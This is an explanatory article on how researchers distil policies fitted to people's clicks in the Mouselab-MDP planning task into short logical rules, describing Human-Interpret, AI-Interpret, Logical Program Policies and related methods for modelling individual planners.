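# Turning a learned planning policy into logical rules that show how a person decides

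## What does it mean to describe planning by a logical rule?

Describing planning by a logical rule means writing one short formula that specifies which information a planner looks at before acting and when the planner stops looking. To get this formula, researchers record a person's information gathering step by step, fit a mathematical function that imitates the recorded steps, and then build a much simpler model that imitates the function. Computer scientists call this last stage distillation. The work is partly about the psychology of decision making, but most of its vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

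### States, actions, rewards and policies

The basic model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which represents a series of choices. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, define it by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count less than near ones. For example, if a monkey climbs a tree with a prize or a penalty at every fork, the state is the monkey's position, an action is a move to the next fork, and the reward is whatever is there. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so how the monkey reached its position doesn't matter.

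A policy is a function that gives, for each state, the next action or a probability for each possible action. Its expected reward is the average total discounted reward it collects over many runs, and the optimal policy has the highest expected reward. A strategy, more loosely, is a general way of choosing, such as starting from the far end. We can write it out state by state as a policy or in one line as a rule.

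### Planning as a series of decisions

The monkey's choices so far concern where to move. A climber who cannot see the prizes must first choose which ones to find out about, in what order, and when to stop and climb. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, treat these choices as a metalevel Markov decision process (MDP). Its states are beliefs, meaning what the planner currently knows about the rewards. Its actions are computations that add to that knowledge, plus an action that ends the planning. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, contrasts this with an ordinary MDP, whose states are states of the world and whose actions are physical behaviour. It also explains that planning needs a sequential model because the value of looking down one branch depends on whether the planner will go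 on to look down others.

The rewards of the metalevel process weigh the effort of thinking against the quality of the decision. In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues define these rewards for the kind of task described below. Each computation earns a fixed negative reward. Stopping earns the expected total of the best available path, with each unknown value counted at its average. The best metalevel policy therefore continues planning only while the expected improvement in the final choice outweighs the penalty for further computation.

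### The Mouselab-MDP task

Experimenters cannot observe planning directly, many different ways of planning lead to the same final choice, and people's accounts of how they planned can be incomplete or inaccurate. Callaway and colleagues therefore use Mouselab-MDP, a task in which people click on a screen to reveal the information they use to plan. It is based on Mouselab, an older experiment in which people click on the cells of a table to uncover the payoffs of several gambles before they choose one. Mouselab cannot capture planning because choosing a gamble has no effect on later choices. Mouselab-MDP replaces the table with a map of connected locations, or nodes, each of which hides a gain or a loss. Participants may click on nodes to reveal their values, for a fee per click, and then move along one path from the start to an end. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024)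 describes the final score as the sum of the values on the chosen path minus the fees.

Each click counts as one planning operation, a recorded step of gathering information before acting, and the fee represents mental effort. Reading a number off a screen is much easier than imagining how a trip or an investment will turn out, and Callaway and colleagues concede that the task drastically simplifies real planning. But it preserves the order in which a person considers the possible outcomes and the point at which the person stops.

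The tree in Skirzyński and colleagues' experiments has twelve nodes with hidden values. The start branches to three first-level nodes. Each of these leads to one second-level node, which leads to two end nodes on the third level, so there are six possible paths. A click costs 1. The computer gives every node one of four values with equal probability, and the three reward settings differ in where the large values lie.

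| Setting | First level | Second level | Third level | Average score of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising spread | ±2, ±4 | ±4, ±8 | ±24, ±48 | 39.97 |
| Falling spread | ±24, ±48 | ±4, ±8 | ±2, ±4 | 30.14 |
| Constant spread | ±5, ±10 | ±5, ±10 | ±5, ±10 | 9.33 |

The rising setting imitates choices like filing one's taxes, where the immediate experience is a poor guide to the eventual value. In all three settings a hidden node is worth 0 on average, so at first only the spread of its possible values makes it worth opening. If a planner in the rising setting may click only once before moving, an end node will hold +24 or +48 half of the time. Otherwise the planner takes a different path, whose expected value is 0. The click is therefore worth (24 + 48)/4 = 18 before the fee of 1. The same calculation gives 3 for a second-level node and 1.5 for a first-level node. A sensible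 planner therefore starts with the end nodes in the rising setting and with the nearest nodes in the falling setting. In the constant setting every first click is worth 3.75 before the fee, and the best next click depends on the values revealed so far, so the strategy is more complicated.

Planning on even this small tree is a large problem. The monkey can stand in only 13 places, but Skirzyński and colleagues put the number of belief states at 4¹², or 16,777,216. That is the number of ways to fill twelve nodes with four possible values, so it counts only boards on which every node is visible. If each node can also be hidden, the total is 5¹², about 244 million.

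### Predicates, rules and decision trees

A rule avoids listing all these states because it picks out clicks by their properties. It is built from predicates, which are functions that take a state and a possible action and return true or false. "End node" depends only on the node the planner is considering clicking. "Observed" depends on the node and on what the planner has opened so far. "Best value found" depends only on the board, so at any moment it is either true for every node or false for every node. The researcher has to write the full set of available predicates, called the predicate vocabulary, in advance.

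Rules combine predicates in disjunctive normal form (DNF): a list of alternatives joined by OR, where each alternative is a list of conditions joined by AND. A condition may carry a NOT. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies*, give an example for the rising setting that has only one alternative:

*not observed AND end node AND NOT best value found*

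The best value in this setting is +48. To apply the rule, a planner checks the three conditions for each node and may click any node that meets all three. At the start, when every node is hidden, the six end nodes meet all three conditions and the six inner nodes fail the second. The rule does not rank the six permitted clicks, and the usual way to turn such a formula into a policy is to give every permitted click the same probability, here 1/6.

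Suppose the first click reveals −24. That node now fails the condition "not observed", so five permitted clicks remain. The second click reveals +24, which is good but not the best value, so planning continues with four permitted clicks. The third click reveals +48. "NOT best value found" is now false for every node, so the rule permits no more clicks. The planner stops planning and moves whenever no clicks are permitted, so the formula needs no separate instruction for stopping. The planner takes the path to the +48 without clicking the two nodes on the way. Together, those nodes can add or subtract at most 12 points, and their average contribution is zero. After subtracting 3 points for the three clicks, the expected score is 48 − 3 = 45.

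Each end node has a 1/4 chance of holding +48. The planner clicks another end node only if none so far has revealed +48, up to a total of six, so the average number of clicks is 1 + 3/4 + (3/4)² + … + (3/4)⁵, or about 3.3. In about 18% of rounds, (3/4)⁶, no end node holds +48, so the planner clicks all six and stops because no hidden end node remains.

The rule differs from the best policy only in those unlucky rounds. According to *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022), the best policy also opens end nodes until +48 appears. If +48 never appears and no single end node is better than all the others, it works backward through the inner nodes until one path looks better than the rest. The rule omits this step but loses little by doing so. Based on the reward values above, it earns about 39.7 points a round on average,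 compared with 39.97 for the best policy. Skirzyński and colleagues report 39.17 points for a flowchart with a slightly different condition, "on the highest level among unobserved nodes". Taken literally, that condition means the planner keeps clicking on inner nodes after opening all the end nodes.

A flowchart of this kind is a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions that ends in a verdict. For the example rule, the questions are whether the node is hidden, whether it is an end node, and whether +48 is still to be found. Three yes answers lead to "click", and any no leads to "don't click". Every decision tree is equivalent to a DNF formula, because each route that ends in "click" is a list of conditions joined by AND, and the routes together are alternatives joined by OR. A DNF formula can also be turned into a tree by testing the conditions of one alternative after another, though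 one form may be longer than the other.

A planner who opens the three first-level nodes first, and then clicks in no recognisable order, needs a formula with two alternatives. Skirzyński and colleagues write it like this, apart from the names of the predicates:

*(not observed AND first-level node AND NOT all first-level nodes observed) OR (not observed AND all first-level nodes observed)*

While any first-level node remains hidden, only the first alternative can hold. Once all of them are revealed, the second alternative permits a click on any hidden node. It is correct because such a planner never violates it, but it gives almost no information about what the planner does next. A formula can fit everything a person did simply because it rules out very little.

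### Teaching a policy and inspecting a person

Researchers turn policies into rules either to teach people to plan better or to understand how people already plan. To teach, they start from the best policy that an algorithm can find for the task and look for a form of it that people can carry out. Skirzyński and colleagues built AI-Interpret, an algorithm that describes policies found by reinforcement learning, for this purpose, and they judged its rules partly by whether people who received them planned better. To understand how people already plan, researchers start from a policy fitted to people's clicks, including their mistakes, and look for a rule that shows how those people decide. Human-Interpret, the algorithm in Skirzyński and colleagues' paper on human strategies, does this. Psychologists had previously identified such strategies by hand. One team went through every participant's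 clicks, trial by trial, to compile a set of 79 strategies.

A rule such as "Open end nodes until +48 appears" is advice if it describes the best policy, and a finding about a person if it describes that person's clicks. A rule meant for teaching can depart from the policy as long as people can follow it and it scores nearly as well, but a rule meant to show how a person decides is wrong if it scores far better than the person. Skirzyński and colleagues give an extreme case in which the policy fitted to people earns a reward of R and the best policy earns 100R. A rule that earns 50R would pass a test that only requires some minimum share of R, but it would describe those people poorly. Even a rule that matches the fitted policy click for click can be wrong about the person, because the policy itself may describe the person poorly.

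The raw policy would serve neither purpose. On this tree it can be written as a table of the value of every click in every belief state, but no learner can memorise 16 million rows, and Skirzyński and colleagues note that rules derived from even a fraction of them would be overwhelmingly numerous. A computer can still use such values to coach people, as the tutoring program of Callaway and colleagues does. It imposes a delay after a poor click and highlights the clicks that would have been better. The learner then has to work out the strategy from the corrections, because the table contains no explicit description of it.

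A table works even less well for inspection, because there is too little data to fill it. Skirzyński and colleagues tested their method on an experiment with 180 participants, who played 30 rounds each. A round contains at most 13 decisions (twelve clicks and the decision to stop). One person makes at most 390 decisions and the whole group at most 70,200, which would leave nearly every row empty.

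A neural network copes with the gaps, because training on some states also shapes its output in similar ones. But its weights are numbers that act jointly on every choice, and a single weight need not correspond to a condition such as "stop at +48". Anyone can run the network on a given board and read off the next click, but a reader can't tell from the weights whether the planner stops because +48 has appeared, because three clicks have gone by, or because any value above 40 is good enough. In the round described earlier, all three criteria lead to the same clicks. They do not all lead to the same clicks in a round where the first click reveals +48, or where the first three reveal nothing good. With a written rule, a reader can say beforehand what the person should do in such rounds.

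## How is a policy learned from one person's decisions?

Human-Interpret takes the recorded clicks of 180 people, sorts their rounds into groups of similar ones, and fits one policy to each group rather than to each person. A rule therefore describes a group of rounds, and it applies to a person only if that person's rounds fall into the group. Other researchers have fitted models to individuals, but these models require either far more decisions from each person or stronger assumptions about how people plan.

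### Recording the steps as well as the choice

Human-Interpret starts from process tracing, which means recording what a person examines before deciding. On the twelve-node tree, the final choice is only one of six paths. A person who opens end nodes until +48 appears will take the path to the +48, and a person who opens all twelve nodes will often take the same path. Someone who opens nothing and picks at random will take it one time in six. Their clicks immediately distinguish these three people. A person can open any number of the twelve nodes in any order, which gives about 1.3 billion possible click sequences.

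Skirzyński and colleagues recount that early researchers fitted mathematical models to the inputs and outputs of people's decisions, and sometimes found that conflicting models fitted the same data equally well. Later researchers asked people to think aloud, and then built computer tasks such as Mouselab. For each participant in such a task, Human-Interpret needs a list that pairs what the person had uncovered at each step with what they did next.

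Recording the steps can also change them. Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies*, cite an earlier comparison of Mouselab with eye tracking. People who had to click for information gathered less of it, and in a somewhat different order, than people who only had to look. Jain and colleagues expect similar differences in Mouselab-MDP. But they note that in much of real planning people can't see the outcomes and have to make an effort to imagine them, so a task with costly clicks may be closer to everyday planning than one with free viewing. They suggest checking this by comparing the plans people make by clicking with those they make in their heads.

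Outside the laboratory, most records contain only final choices. The record of a chess game, for example, lists the moves but not the options the players considered and rejected. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest giving a player a second board for trying out continuations before making a move on the real one. Each trial move would then count as a planning operation.

### The softmax policy

Human-Interpret represents each way of planning as a softmax policy, a formula that turns scores into probabilities. Every available action *a* in state *s* gets a score, which is a weighted sum of features. The probability of the action is

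P(*a* | *s*) = exp(*w* · *f*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*w* · *f*(*s*, *b*)),

where *f*(*s*, *a*) is the list of feature values, *w* is the list of weights, and the sum runs over all available actions *b*, including the decision to stop. The features are numbers or yes-or-no properties. Skirzyński and colleagues derived some of them from the predicate vocabulary and designed the others by hand. There are 19:

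| Subject | Features |
|---|---|
| Position of the node | its level; whether it is a first-level node; whether it is an end node |
| Opened nodes nearby | how many on its level; how many siblings; how many children; whether its parent is open; the longest unbroken run of open nodes beyond it; the smallest number on any path through it |
| The previous click | whether it opened the node's parent; whether it revealed the highest possible value |
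| Uncertainty | spread of values on its level; spread of values among its children; spread of the values already visible on its level |
| Promise of the path | whether the node is on the best path so far; whether it is on the second-best; whether its path is worth more than 0 |
| Stopping | expected reward for stopping now; a constant equal to 0 for stopping and −1 for every click |

If "end node" has a weight of 3 and every other weight is 0, then at the start of a round each of the six end nodes scores 3, while the six inner nodes and the decision to stop score 0. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(0) is 1, each end node has a probability of 20.1/127.5, or 16%, and every other action has a probability of 0.8%. The weight of the stopping constant represents reluctance to click. Raising it from 0 to 4 takes 4 points off every click and nothing off stopping, so the probability of stopping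 at once rises from 0.8% to 30%.

Unlike a rule, this policy gives even an odd click a small probability, so one slip does not rule out an otherwise good description of a person. The policy scores a click by its weighted features, so it can also generalise to boards that nobody in the data saw.

### Sorting rounds into clusters

The data contain 5,400 click sequences, 30 from each participant. Skirzyński and colleagues describe 20 training rounds and 10 test rounds, while Jain and colleagues describe 10 and 20. A control group got no feedback, a second group got feedback on its first move, and a third got feedback on every click, which the experimenters had designed to teach the best strategy. The clusters therefore mix people who worked out how to plan on their own with people coached by a program.

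Human-Interpret sorts the sequences using expectation-maximisation, a standard method for grouping items when their groups aren't known in advance. It starts with *k* softmax policies. It computes how probable each sequence is under each policy, then refits each policy, giving the most weight to the sequences it fits best. It repeats these two steps until the fit hardly improves. The objective printed in the paper adds up the probabilities of all clicks under all policies. Taken literally, that objective would make the optimal weights the same for every cluster, so it is probably shorthand that leaves out the membership probabilities.

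The method assigns sequences to clusters, and each sequence is one round, so the same person can appear in several clusters. If all *k* clusters are equally common, the probability that a round belongs to a given cluster is the probability of its clicks under that cluster's policy divided by the sum of their probabilities under all *k* policies. A description of a person would then be a list of 30 cluster assignments, one per round. A habit peculiar to one participant is unlikely to get its own cluster, because that participant supplies only 30 of the 5,400 sequences (0.6%).

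### From a cluster to demonstrations

Human-Interpret then replaces each softmax policy with a much more rule-like one, which gives equal probability to the top-rated actions and zero to all others. In the example without the stopping weight, the six end nodes tie for the top rating, so each now has a probability of 1/6, and the policy no longer occasionally clicks a lower-rated node.

The conversion can also distort a policy badly. With the stopping weight of 4, the softmax policy clicks on something 70% of the time. But it spreads most of that probability over six equivalent end nodes, at 11% each, while stopping has a probability of 30%. Stopping is the single top-rated action, so the converted policy never clicks. In the published results, one cluster yielded the rule "Do not click", although more than half of the recorded operations in that cluster conflicted with it. Skirzyński and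 colleagues suspect that the clustering grouped rounds that were too diverse. Splitting probability among equivalent clicks could also produce such a rule.

Human-Interpret then runs the converted policy on the task and records the states and actions as demonstrations. The algorithm builds a rule from these demonstrations. The published test used 128 simulated rounds for each cluster, and simulation can supply as many clean examples as the algorithm needs. Because the demonstrations are simulated, the algorithm imitates the policy's clicks rather than human clicks at this stage.

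### Choosing the number of strategies

Nobody knows beforehand how many strategies the participants used, so Skirzyński and colleagues ran the whole procedure with each number of clusters from 1 to 20. A single run through all 20 models has 210 clusters to fit and describe. They discarded any model in which the algorithm failed to find a rule for at least one cluster, because they reasoned that a partly described model would not help anyone understand planning.

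Human-Interpret scores the remaining models on the human clicks, using the finished rules instead of the softmax policies. Each rule has an error rate ε. The actions it permits share a probability of 1 − ε, and those it forbids share ε. If a rule permits six of the 13 actions and ε is 0.1, each permitted action has a probability of 0.9/6, or 15%, and each forbidden one 0.1/7, or 1.4%. Multiplying the probabilities of all the operations in a round gives the round's probability under that rule, and averaging over the rules gives its probability under the model. The final score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which improves with the probability of the data and worsens with each additional free parameter. Without this penalty for parameters, models with more clusters would nearly always score better.

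Separate runs of Human-Interpret can produce different sets of strategies, so Skirzyński and colleagues ran it ten times and kept only the strategies that appeared in at least seven runs. To choose that threshold, they did 21 runs, formed every possible set of ten, and picked the threshold that agreed best with the strategies Jain and colleagues had found by hand in the same experiment. They tuned the threshold on 70% of the sets and checked it on the rest, but the check was not independent because all the sets came from the same 21 runs. A researcher with a new task would have no hand-identified strategies to compare against, and would have to assume that seven works there too.

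### What one person's data would have to supply

A researcher could fit the softmax formula to one participant by finding the 19 weights that make that person's clicks most probable, but one person provides little data. Someone who follows the example rule of opening end nodes until +48 appears makes about 3.3 clicks a round and then stops, so 30 rounds yield about 130 decisions, many of them nearly identical. A person who never clicks provides 30 identical decisions, from which a researcher can infer a reluctance to click but not which node the person would open first if clicks cost less.

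Partial pooling is the usual compromise between fitting each person alone and fitting everyone together. Each person gets a separate set of weights, but the fitting procedure pulls these weights towards the group average. In a simple version, the researcher chooses the weights *w* that maximise

(log-probability of the person's clicks) − λ‖*w* − *w̄*‖²,

where *w̄* is the group average and λ sets the strength of the pull. If λ is zero, the group has no influence, and if λ is very large, everyone ends up with the same policy. In between, the average dominates for a person with few clicks and matters less as the clicks accumulate. Human-Interpret has no such intermediate level, because all the rounds in a cluster share one policy.

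More rounds help only if the person keeps planning in the same way, and people often change strategies. Jain and colleagues found that the most common strategy in the rising setting, a search for the best possible end node, accounted for 36.6% of all rounds. About 55% of participants used it at least once, but even they used it in only 63% of their rounds. A single policy fitted to all of a person's rounds may therefore average several strategies and match none of them.

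### Tracking one person round by round

Jain and colleagues' method, the Computational Microscope, follows individuals through these changes. It chooses from 79 strategies that the researchers compiled by hand, so it doesn't have to estimate a new policy for each person. The strategies include planning nothing, opening all the first-level nodes, and searching the end nodes and then working backward from the best one. For each strategy, the researchers simulated clicks and fitted a softmax policy with 51 features to them. The person's own data are then needed only to infer which of the 79 policies the person used in each round and how noisily they followed it.

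A single round can be ambiguous, so the method also uses the rounds before and after it. It treats the strategies as the hidden states of a Markov model. All 79 are equally probable in the first round. From one round to the next, the person keeps the same strategy with probability *p* or jumps to each of the other 78 with probability (1 − *p*)/78. Jain and colleagues also tested versions in which people drift gradually between similar strategies, but abrupt jumps fitted the data best. An algorithm then finds the most probable sequence of strategies given all the person's clicks.

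If *p* is 0.5, for example, a person is 78 times as likely to keep the same strategy as to switch to any particular other one. For the method to infer that someone left a strategy for one round and then returned to it, the clicks in that round must be more than 78², or 6,084, times as probable under the other strategy as under the original one. This makes the method less likely to mistake a stray click for a change of strategy, but it can also miss a real one-round trial of another strategy unless the clicks in that round were very distinctive.

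Jain and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 simulated participants, who played 31 rounds each and changed strategies in different ways. It identified the correct strategy in 80% of rounds and the correct type of strategy, out of 13, in 92%. The simulated participants used the same 79 strategies that the method chooses from, so the test measures only how well it distinguishes those strategies, and people may use others. On human data from the rising setting, the best-fitting strategies gave recorded clicks an average probability of 0.38, compared with 0.10 for random clicking. The method also detected the effect of coaching. By its estimates, participants who got feedback on every click used the best strategy in 58% of rounds, compared with 31% for those who got none.

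Most of the participants' inferred sequences of strategies (86%) were unique. Common patterns appeared only when the researchers replaced each strategy with its broader type.

The fixed list lets the method infer something about a person from 30 rounds, but it also limits which strategies the method can find. Skirzyński and colleagues propose using Human-Interpret to discover and describe the strategies in a pool of participants, then using the Computational Microscope to assign each person's rounds to those strategies. This would produce rules learned from the group and a record of when each person followed them.

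### Letting the policy itself change

Another approach is to fit a policy to one person and let its weights change as the person learns. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* does this for 349 people who played 120 rounds each. In the task, exactly one branch begins with a gain, and its two end nodes hold +50 and −50. A click costs 1 on the nearest nodes, 3 on the middle ones and 30 on the end nodes. The best strategy is to find the branch that begins with a gain, open exactly one of its end nodes, and go to that node if it holds +50 or to the other if it holds −50. Participants used this strategy in 0.79% of first rounds and 28.57% of last rounds.

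The main model is a softmax policy with 63 features. After each round it shifts the weights by

*α* Σ *γ*^(*t*−1) *r*ₜ ∇ log P(*c*ₜ | *b*ₜ),

where *c*ₜ is the planning operation at step *t*, *b*ₜ is what the person knew at the time, *r*ₜ is the resulting reward or cost, *α* is the learning rate and *γ* discounts later steps. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the operation more probable, so rewarded operations become more likely in later rounds and costly ones less likely. For each person, the fit has to determine 63 starting weights, the two learning parameters and a setting for randomness, 66 numbers in all.

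Models that allow some change over time were the better fit for about 90% of participants. Among these models, learning from reward fitted 61% of people best, and habit, in which people tend to repeat earlier clicks whatever the result, fitted the other 39% best. But 21 of the 121 people in the habit group opened every node early on, worked out the layout and then switched to the best strategy, so they had probably learned in a way that none of the models could represent. The reward-learning models improve only gradually, and in simulations with the fitted parameters, the simulated learners also discovered the strategy more slowly than the participants had. *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (2025) returns to the same experiment and adds more learning mechanisms to the model.

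Felso's doctoral dissertation, which also uses Mouselab-MDP, characterises individuals by the costs that planning has for them, such as a cost for looking further into the future. Planning that looks poor when judged by the experimenter's fees may be the best possible for someone with a high cost for looking ahead. These costs offer a reason for a person's clicks, which feature weights only summarise.

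### Neural networks for individuals

All the models so far depend on features or strategies a researcher has chosen. A recurrent neural network needs fewer such choices, because it learns from the data what to carry in its internal state from one decision to the next. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fits very small networks to individual animals and people. In the tasks, the subject repeatedly chooses between options whose chances of reward change over time. A trial is usually a single choice followed by its outcome.

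Networks with one to four units predicted the animals' choices better than all of the more than 30 conventional models tested, and they are small enough to inspect. In one fitted to a monkey's choices, the value of the chosen option drifted towards that of the alternative after an unrewarded choice, whereas in standard models it decays to zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a conventional model, its predictions improved and became nearly as accurate as the network's.

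This flexibility requires more data. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, compared with two to ten in a conventional model. It predicted worse than conventional models until it had 500 to 3,000 trials from a subject, and better after that. Few experiments with people collect that many trials, so Ji-An and colleagues also used other subjects' data. They trained a large "teacher" network on all subjects, with a label for each, and then trained a tiny "student" network on one subject's trials to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than the choices alone. For a representative mouse in one task, the student beat the best conventional model with 350 trials, whereas a network trained only on that mouse needed 3,000.

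The same method worked for people who supplied only 150 to 200 trials each, in three tasks with 918 to 1,961 participants. The best student networks had 5 to 20 units, but even networks with two to four units predicted better than conventional models with the same number of internal variables. Ji-An and colleagues describe the improvements as statistically robust but in some cases small. Because the conventional models were also fitted to individuals, the improvements show how much accuracy is gained by using a flexible network instead of a simple model of the same person, not by using a personal model instead of a group model.

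These trial counts can't be compared directly with rounds of Mouselab-MDP, because one round can contain up to 13 decisions with up to 13 options each. The tasks used to train these networks also record only the subject's choices, so the networks describe how someone learns from rewards but not which information they looked up before choosing. A similar network for planning would have to learn from click sequences, and with 30 rounds per person it would almost certainly need a teacher trained on many other people.

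## How is a policy turned into a short logical rule?

Each simulated demonstration pairs a board with the click that the fitted policy makes on it. AI-Interpret searches for a short formula that permits those clicks and forbids the ones the policy avoids. It produces the formulas with an earlier method, Logical Program Policies (LPP), and adds a limit on their length, a test of how many points following them earns, and a procedure for discarding demonstrations that prevent a short formula from fitting.

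### Logical Program Policies

In *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a game from five demonstrations or fewer. Their six games are played on grids of varying size, and every action is a click on one cell, so the problem resembles Mouselab-MDP. In one game, a version of Nim, two players take turns removing matchsticks from two columns, and whoever takes the last one wins.

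LPP imitates a player by sorting every possible click on every board into permitted or forbidden, so it needs examples of both. The demonstrated clicks are the positive examples. For negative examples, Silver and colleagues use every other click that was available on the same board. Some of these are mislabelled, because a player may have several equally good moves and can show only one. Such errors are a small fraction of the total in the grid games, but they would be a large fraction on the planning tree. At the start of a round in the rising setting, all six end nodes are equally good, so after a click on one of them, the other five would be wrongly labelled as negative. That is five of the eleven negative examples from that click.

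AI-Interpret avoids this by using only the clicks that the policy rates as inferior. This is a good reason to fit a policy before looking for a rule, because a policy rates every available click, while a person's record contains only the clicks they chose.

LPP then converts each pair of board and click into a vector of true and false values, with one entry per predicate. With the predicates "observed", "end node" and "best value found", a click on an end node at the start of a round becomes (false, true, false), and a click on an inner node becomes (false, false, false). This produces a table with one row per click, each labelled positive or negative.

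An off-the-shelf program learns a decision tree from this table. It splits the table on the predicate that best separates the positive rows from the negative ones, then repeats this in each part. LPP then converts the tree's paths that end in "permitted" into a DNF formula, and the resulting policy chooses among the permitted clicks with equal probability. If a formula permits nothing, Silver and colleagues' policy picks any action at random, whereas a planner in Mouselab-MDP stops.

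Many formulas can fit the same demonstrations, so LPP scores each one by its posterior probability:

P(*f* | *D*) ∝ P(*f*) × Π π_*f*(*a* | *s*).

Here *f* is the formula, *D* is the set of demonstrations, π_*f* is the policy that *f* induces, and the product runs over all demonstrated pairs of state *s* and action *a*. P(*f*) is the prior, the formula's probability before any data. It is the product of the probabilities of the formula's predicates, so each additional predicate lowers it, and a complex predicate lowers it more than a simple one.

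LPP multiplies the probabilities of all the demonstrated clicks, which favours strict formulas. At the start of a round, "not observed" permits twelve clicks and gives each a probability of 1/12. Adding "end node" cuts the permitted clicks to six, which doubles the probability of each demonstrated first click on an end node. If the vocabulary held 14,206 equally probable predicates, the extra predicate would divide the prior by 14,206, but fourteen such first clicks would outweigh this by multiplying the likelihood by 2¹⁴, or 16,384. LPP therefore avoids formulas that fit everything because they rule out very little. If a formula rules out even one demonstrated click, that click has a probability of zero, and so does the whole set of demonstrations.

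The formula with the highest posterior probability is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) formula. Silver and colleagues average the predictions of the 25 best formulas, which improves play modestly. AI-Interpret uses only the MAP formula, because people need a single formula to read.

The search starts with the most probable predicates and gradually adds less probable ones, running the tree learner several times at each step. Because the tree learner assembles the formulas, LPP has to search only through predicates. For Nim, it found a winning policy after trying fewer than 100 predicates, while an exhaustive search through whole formulas would have had more than 13.5 billion candidates. With five demonstrations or fewer, LPP learned to win every test instance of all six games. Neural networks designed for grids needed 100 to 1,000 demonstrations to do the same in Nim and 500 to 5,000 in a simple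 chess problem. Much of this advantage comes from the logical structure. When Silver and colleagues gave the same kind of predicates to an ordinary neural network, it lost every test instance of two games.

The best formula for each game contained between 9 and 97 predicates. Silver and colleagues found redundant conditions in at least one formula, which they attribute to the tree learner picking its splits greedily. A 97-predicate formula is easier to inspect than a network's weights, but it is too long for anyone to keep in mind while planning.

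### How AI-Interpret shortens the formula

AI-Interpret begins by evaluating every predicate on every demonstration. A policy that opens end nodes until +48 appears makes about 420 clicks in 128 simulated rounds. Evaluating the predicates on those clicks produces about six million true-or-false values, before counting any negative examples. Skirzyński and colleagues report that this step takes up to an hour per policy and that finding the formula takes up to another hour.

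The algorithm then groups the vectors by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. These clusters contain single clicks made by one policy, unlike the clusters of whole rounds that Human-Interpret uses to fit its policies. Ideally, each cluster of clicks contains one kind of behaviour, such as opening end nodes or checking the nodes on the way to a prize.

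Each cluster *C* receives a value:

V(*C*) = P(LPP(*C*) | *C*) × |*C*| / |*D*|.

LPP(*C*) is the formula that LPP finds for the cluster alone, P(LPP(*C*) | *C*) is the posterior probability of that formula, and |*C*|/|*D*| is the cluster's share of all demonstrations. A cluster therefore has a low value if it is small or if no single formula for it has a high posterior probability.

The main loop works like this:

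1. Run LPP on all remaining demonstrations, allowing conjunctions of one condition, then two, and so on up to a maximum of *d*. A conjunction is one of the formula's alternatives.
2. Simulate the policy that each candidate formula induces, and calculate its average return.
3. If a candidate passes the acceptance test, output it and stop.
4. Otherwise remove the cluster with the lowest value and go back to step 1.

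A formula passes the acceptance test if its return ratio reaches a threshold α. The return ratio is the average reward from following the formula divided by the average reward from following the policy.

This procedure approximates an optimisation problem. Let *D′* be the part of *D* that the formula has to explain, and let *J* be the expected return of a policy. The task is to

maximise |*D′*| over all subsets *D′* of *D* and all formulas *f* in the vocabulary, subject to three constraints:

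- *f* permits every click in *D′* and forbids the negative examples;
- no conjunction in *f* has more than *d* conditions;
- *J*(π_*f*) / *J*(π) ≥ α.

AI-Interpret looks for a short formula that yields enough reward when followed and explains as many demonstrations as possible. Finding an exact solution is infeasible because 420 demonstrations have more than 10¹²⁶ subsets. Human-Interpret uses four clusters of demonstrations, so the loop runs at most four times.

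The algorithm is fast, but V(*C*) only measures how easily LPP can describe a cluster on its own, not whether the cluster conflicts with the others. If a large, tidy cluster causes the conflict, the algorithm will throw out smaller, harmless ones first, and it never puts a cluster back.

| Setting | AI-Interpret | Human-Interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | return ratio of at least 0.7 | difference in return of at most 0.2 times the best policy's return |
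| Tolerance | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Most conditions in a conjunction (*d*) | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated rounds per candidate | 100,000 | 10,000 |

A longer formula has more conditions, so the method chooses it over a shorter one only if it improves the return by more than the tolerance.

A threshold of 0.7 is lenient. In the rising setting, a formula can pass while earning 12 points a round less than the best policy. A planner who opens any three end nodes and then stops, whatever they contain, averages about 31.9 points, or 80% of the best policy's score. The test therefore does little to make the formula resemble the policy. The resemblance has to come from LPP, which fits the formula to the clicks.

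Human-Interpret needs a different test because its policies imitate people, and some people earn almost nothing. Someone who never clicks averages zero points, and a ratio with zero in the denominator is undefined. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore use the divergence

div(π_*f*) = (*J*(π_*f*) − *J*(π)) / *J*(π_opt),

where π is the policy fitted to people and π_opt is the best policy for the task. With a limit of 0.2 and a best score of 39.97, a rule may differ from the fitted policy by about 8 points a round. The formula as printed has no absolute value, so a rule that earned far less than the policy would have a negative divergence and pass automatically. But the parameter list describes the limit as a maximum difference, which suggests that it applies in both directions.

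The 8-point margin is wide for people who plan very little. A rule that opens one second-level node and then stops earns 2 points on average, so if return were the only test, it would be accepted as a description of someone who never clicks.

### Writing the predicate vocabulary

AI-Interpret can use only the predicates that a researcher has supplied. For Mouselab-MDP there are about 45 hand-written building blocks, which fall into a few families:

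| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Position | the node is an end node; the node is on level 2 |
| Values nearby | the node's parent holds the highest value possible on its level; the node lies on a path with a visible +48 |
| Previous click | it opened the node's sibling; it revealed the highest possible value |
| Whole board | all end nodes are open; at least *n* nodes are open; stopping now would earn at least 30 |

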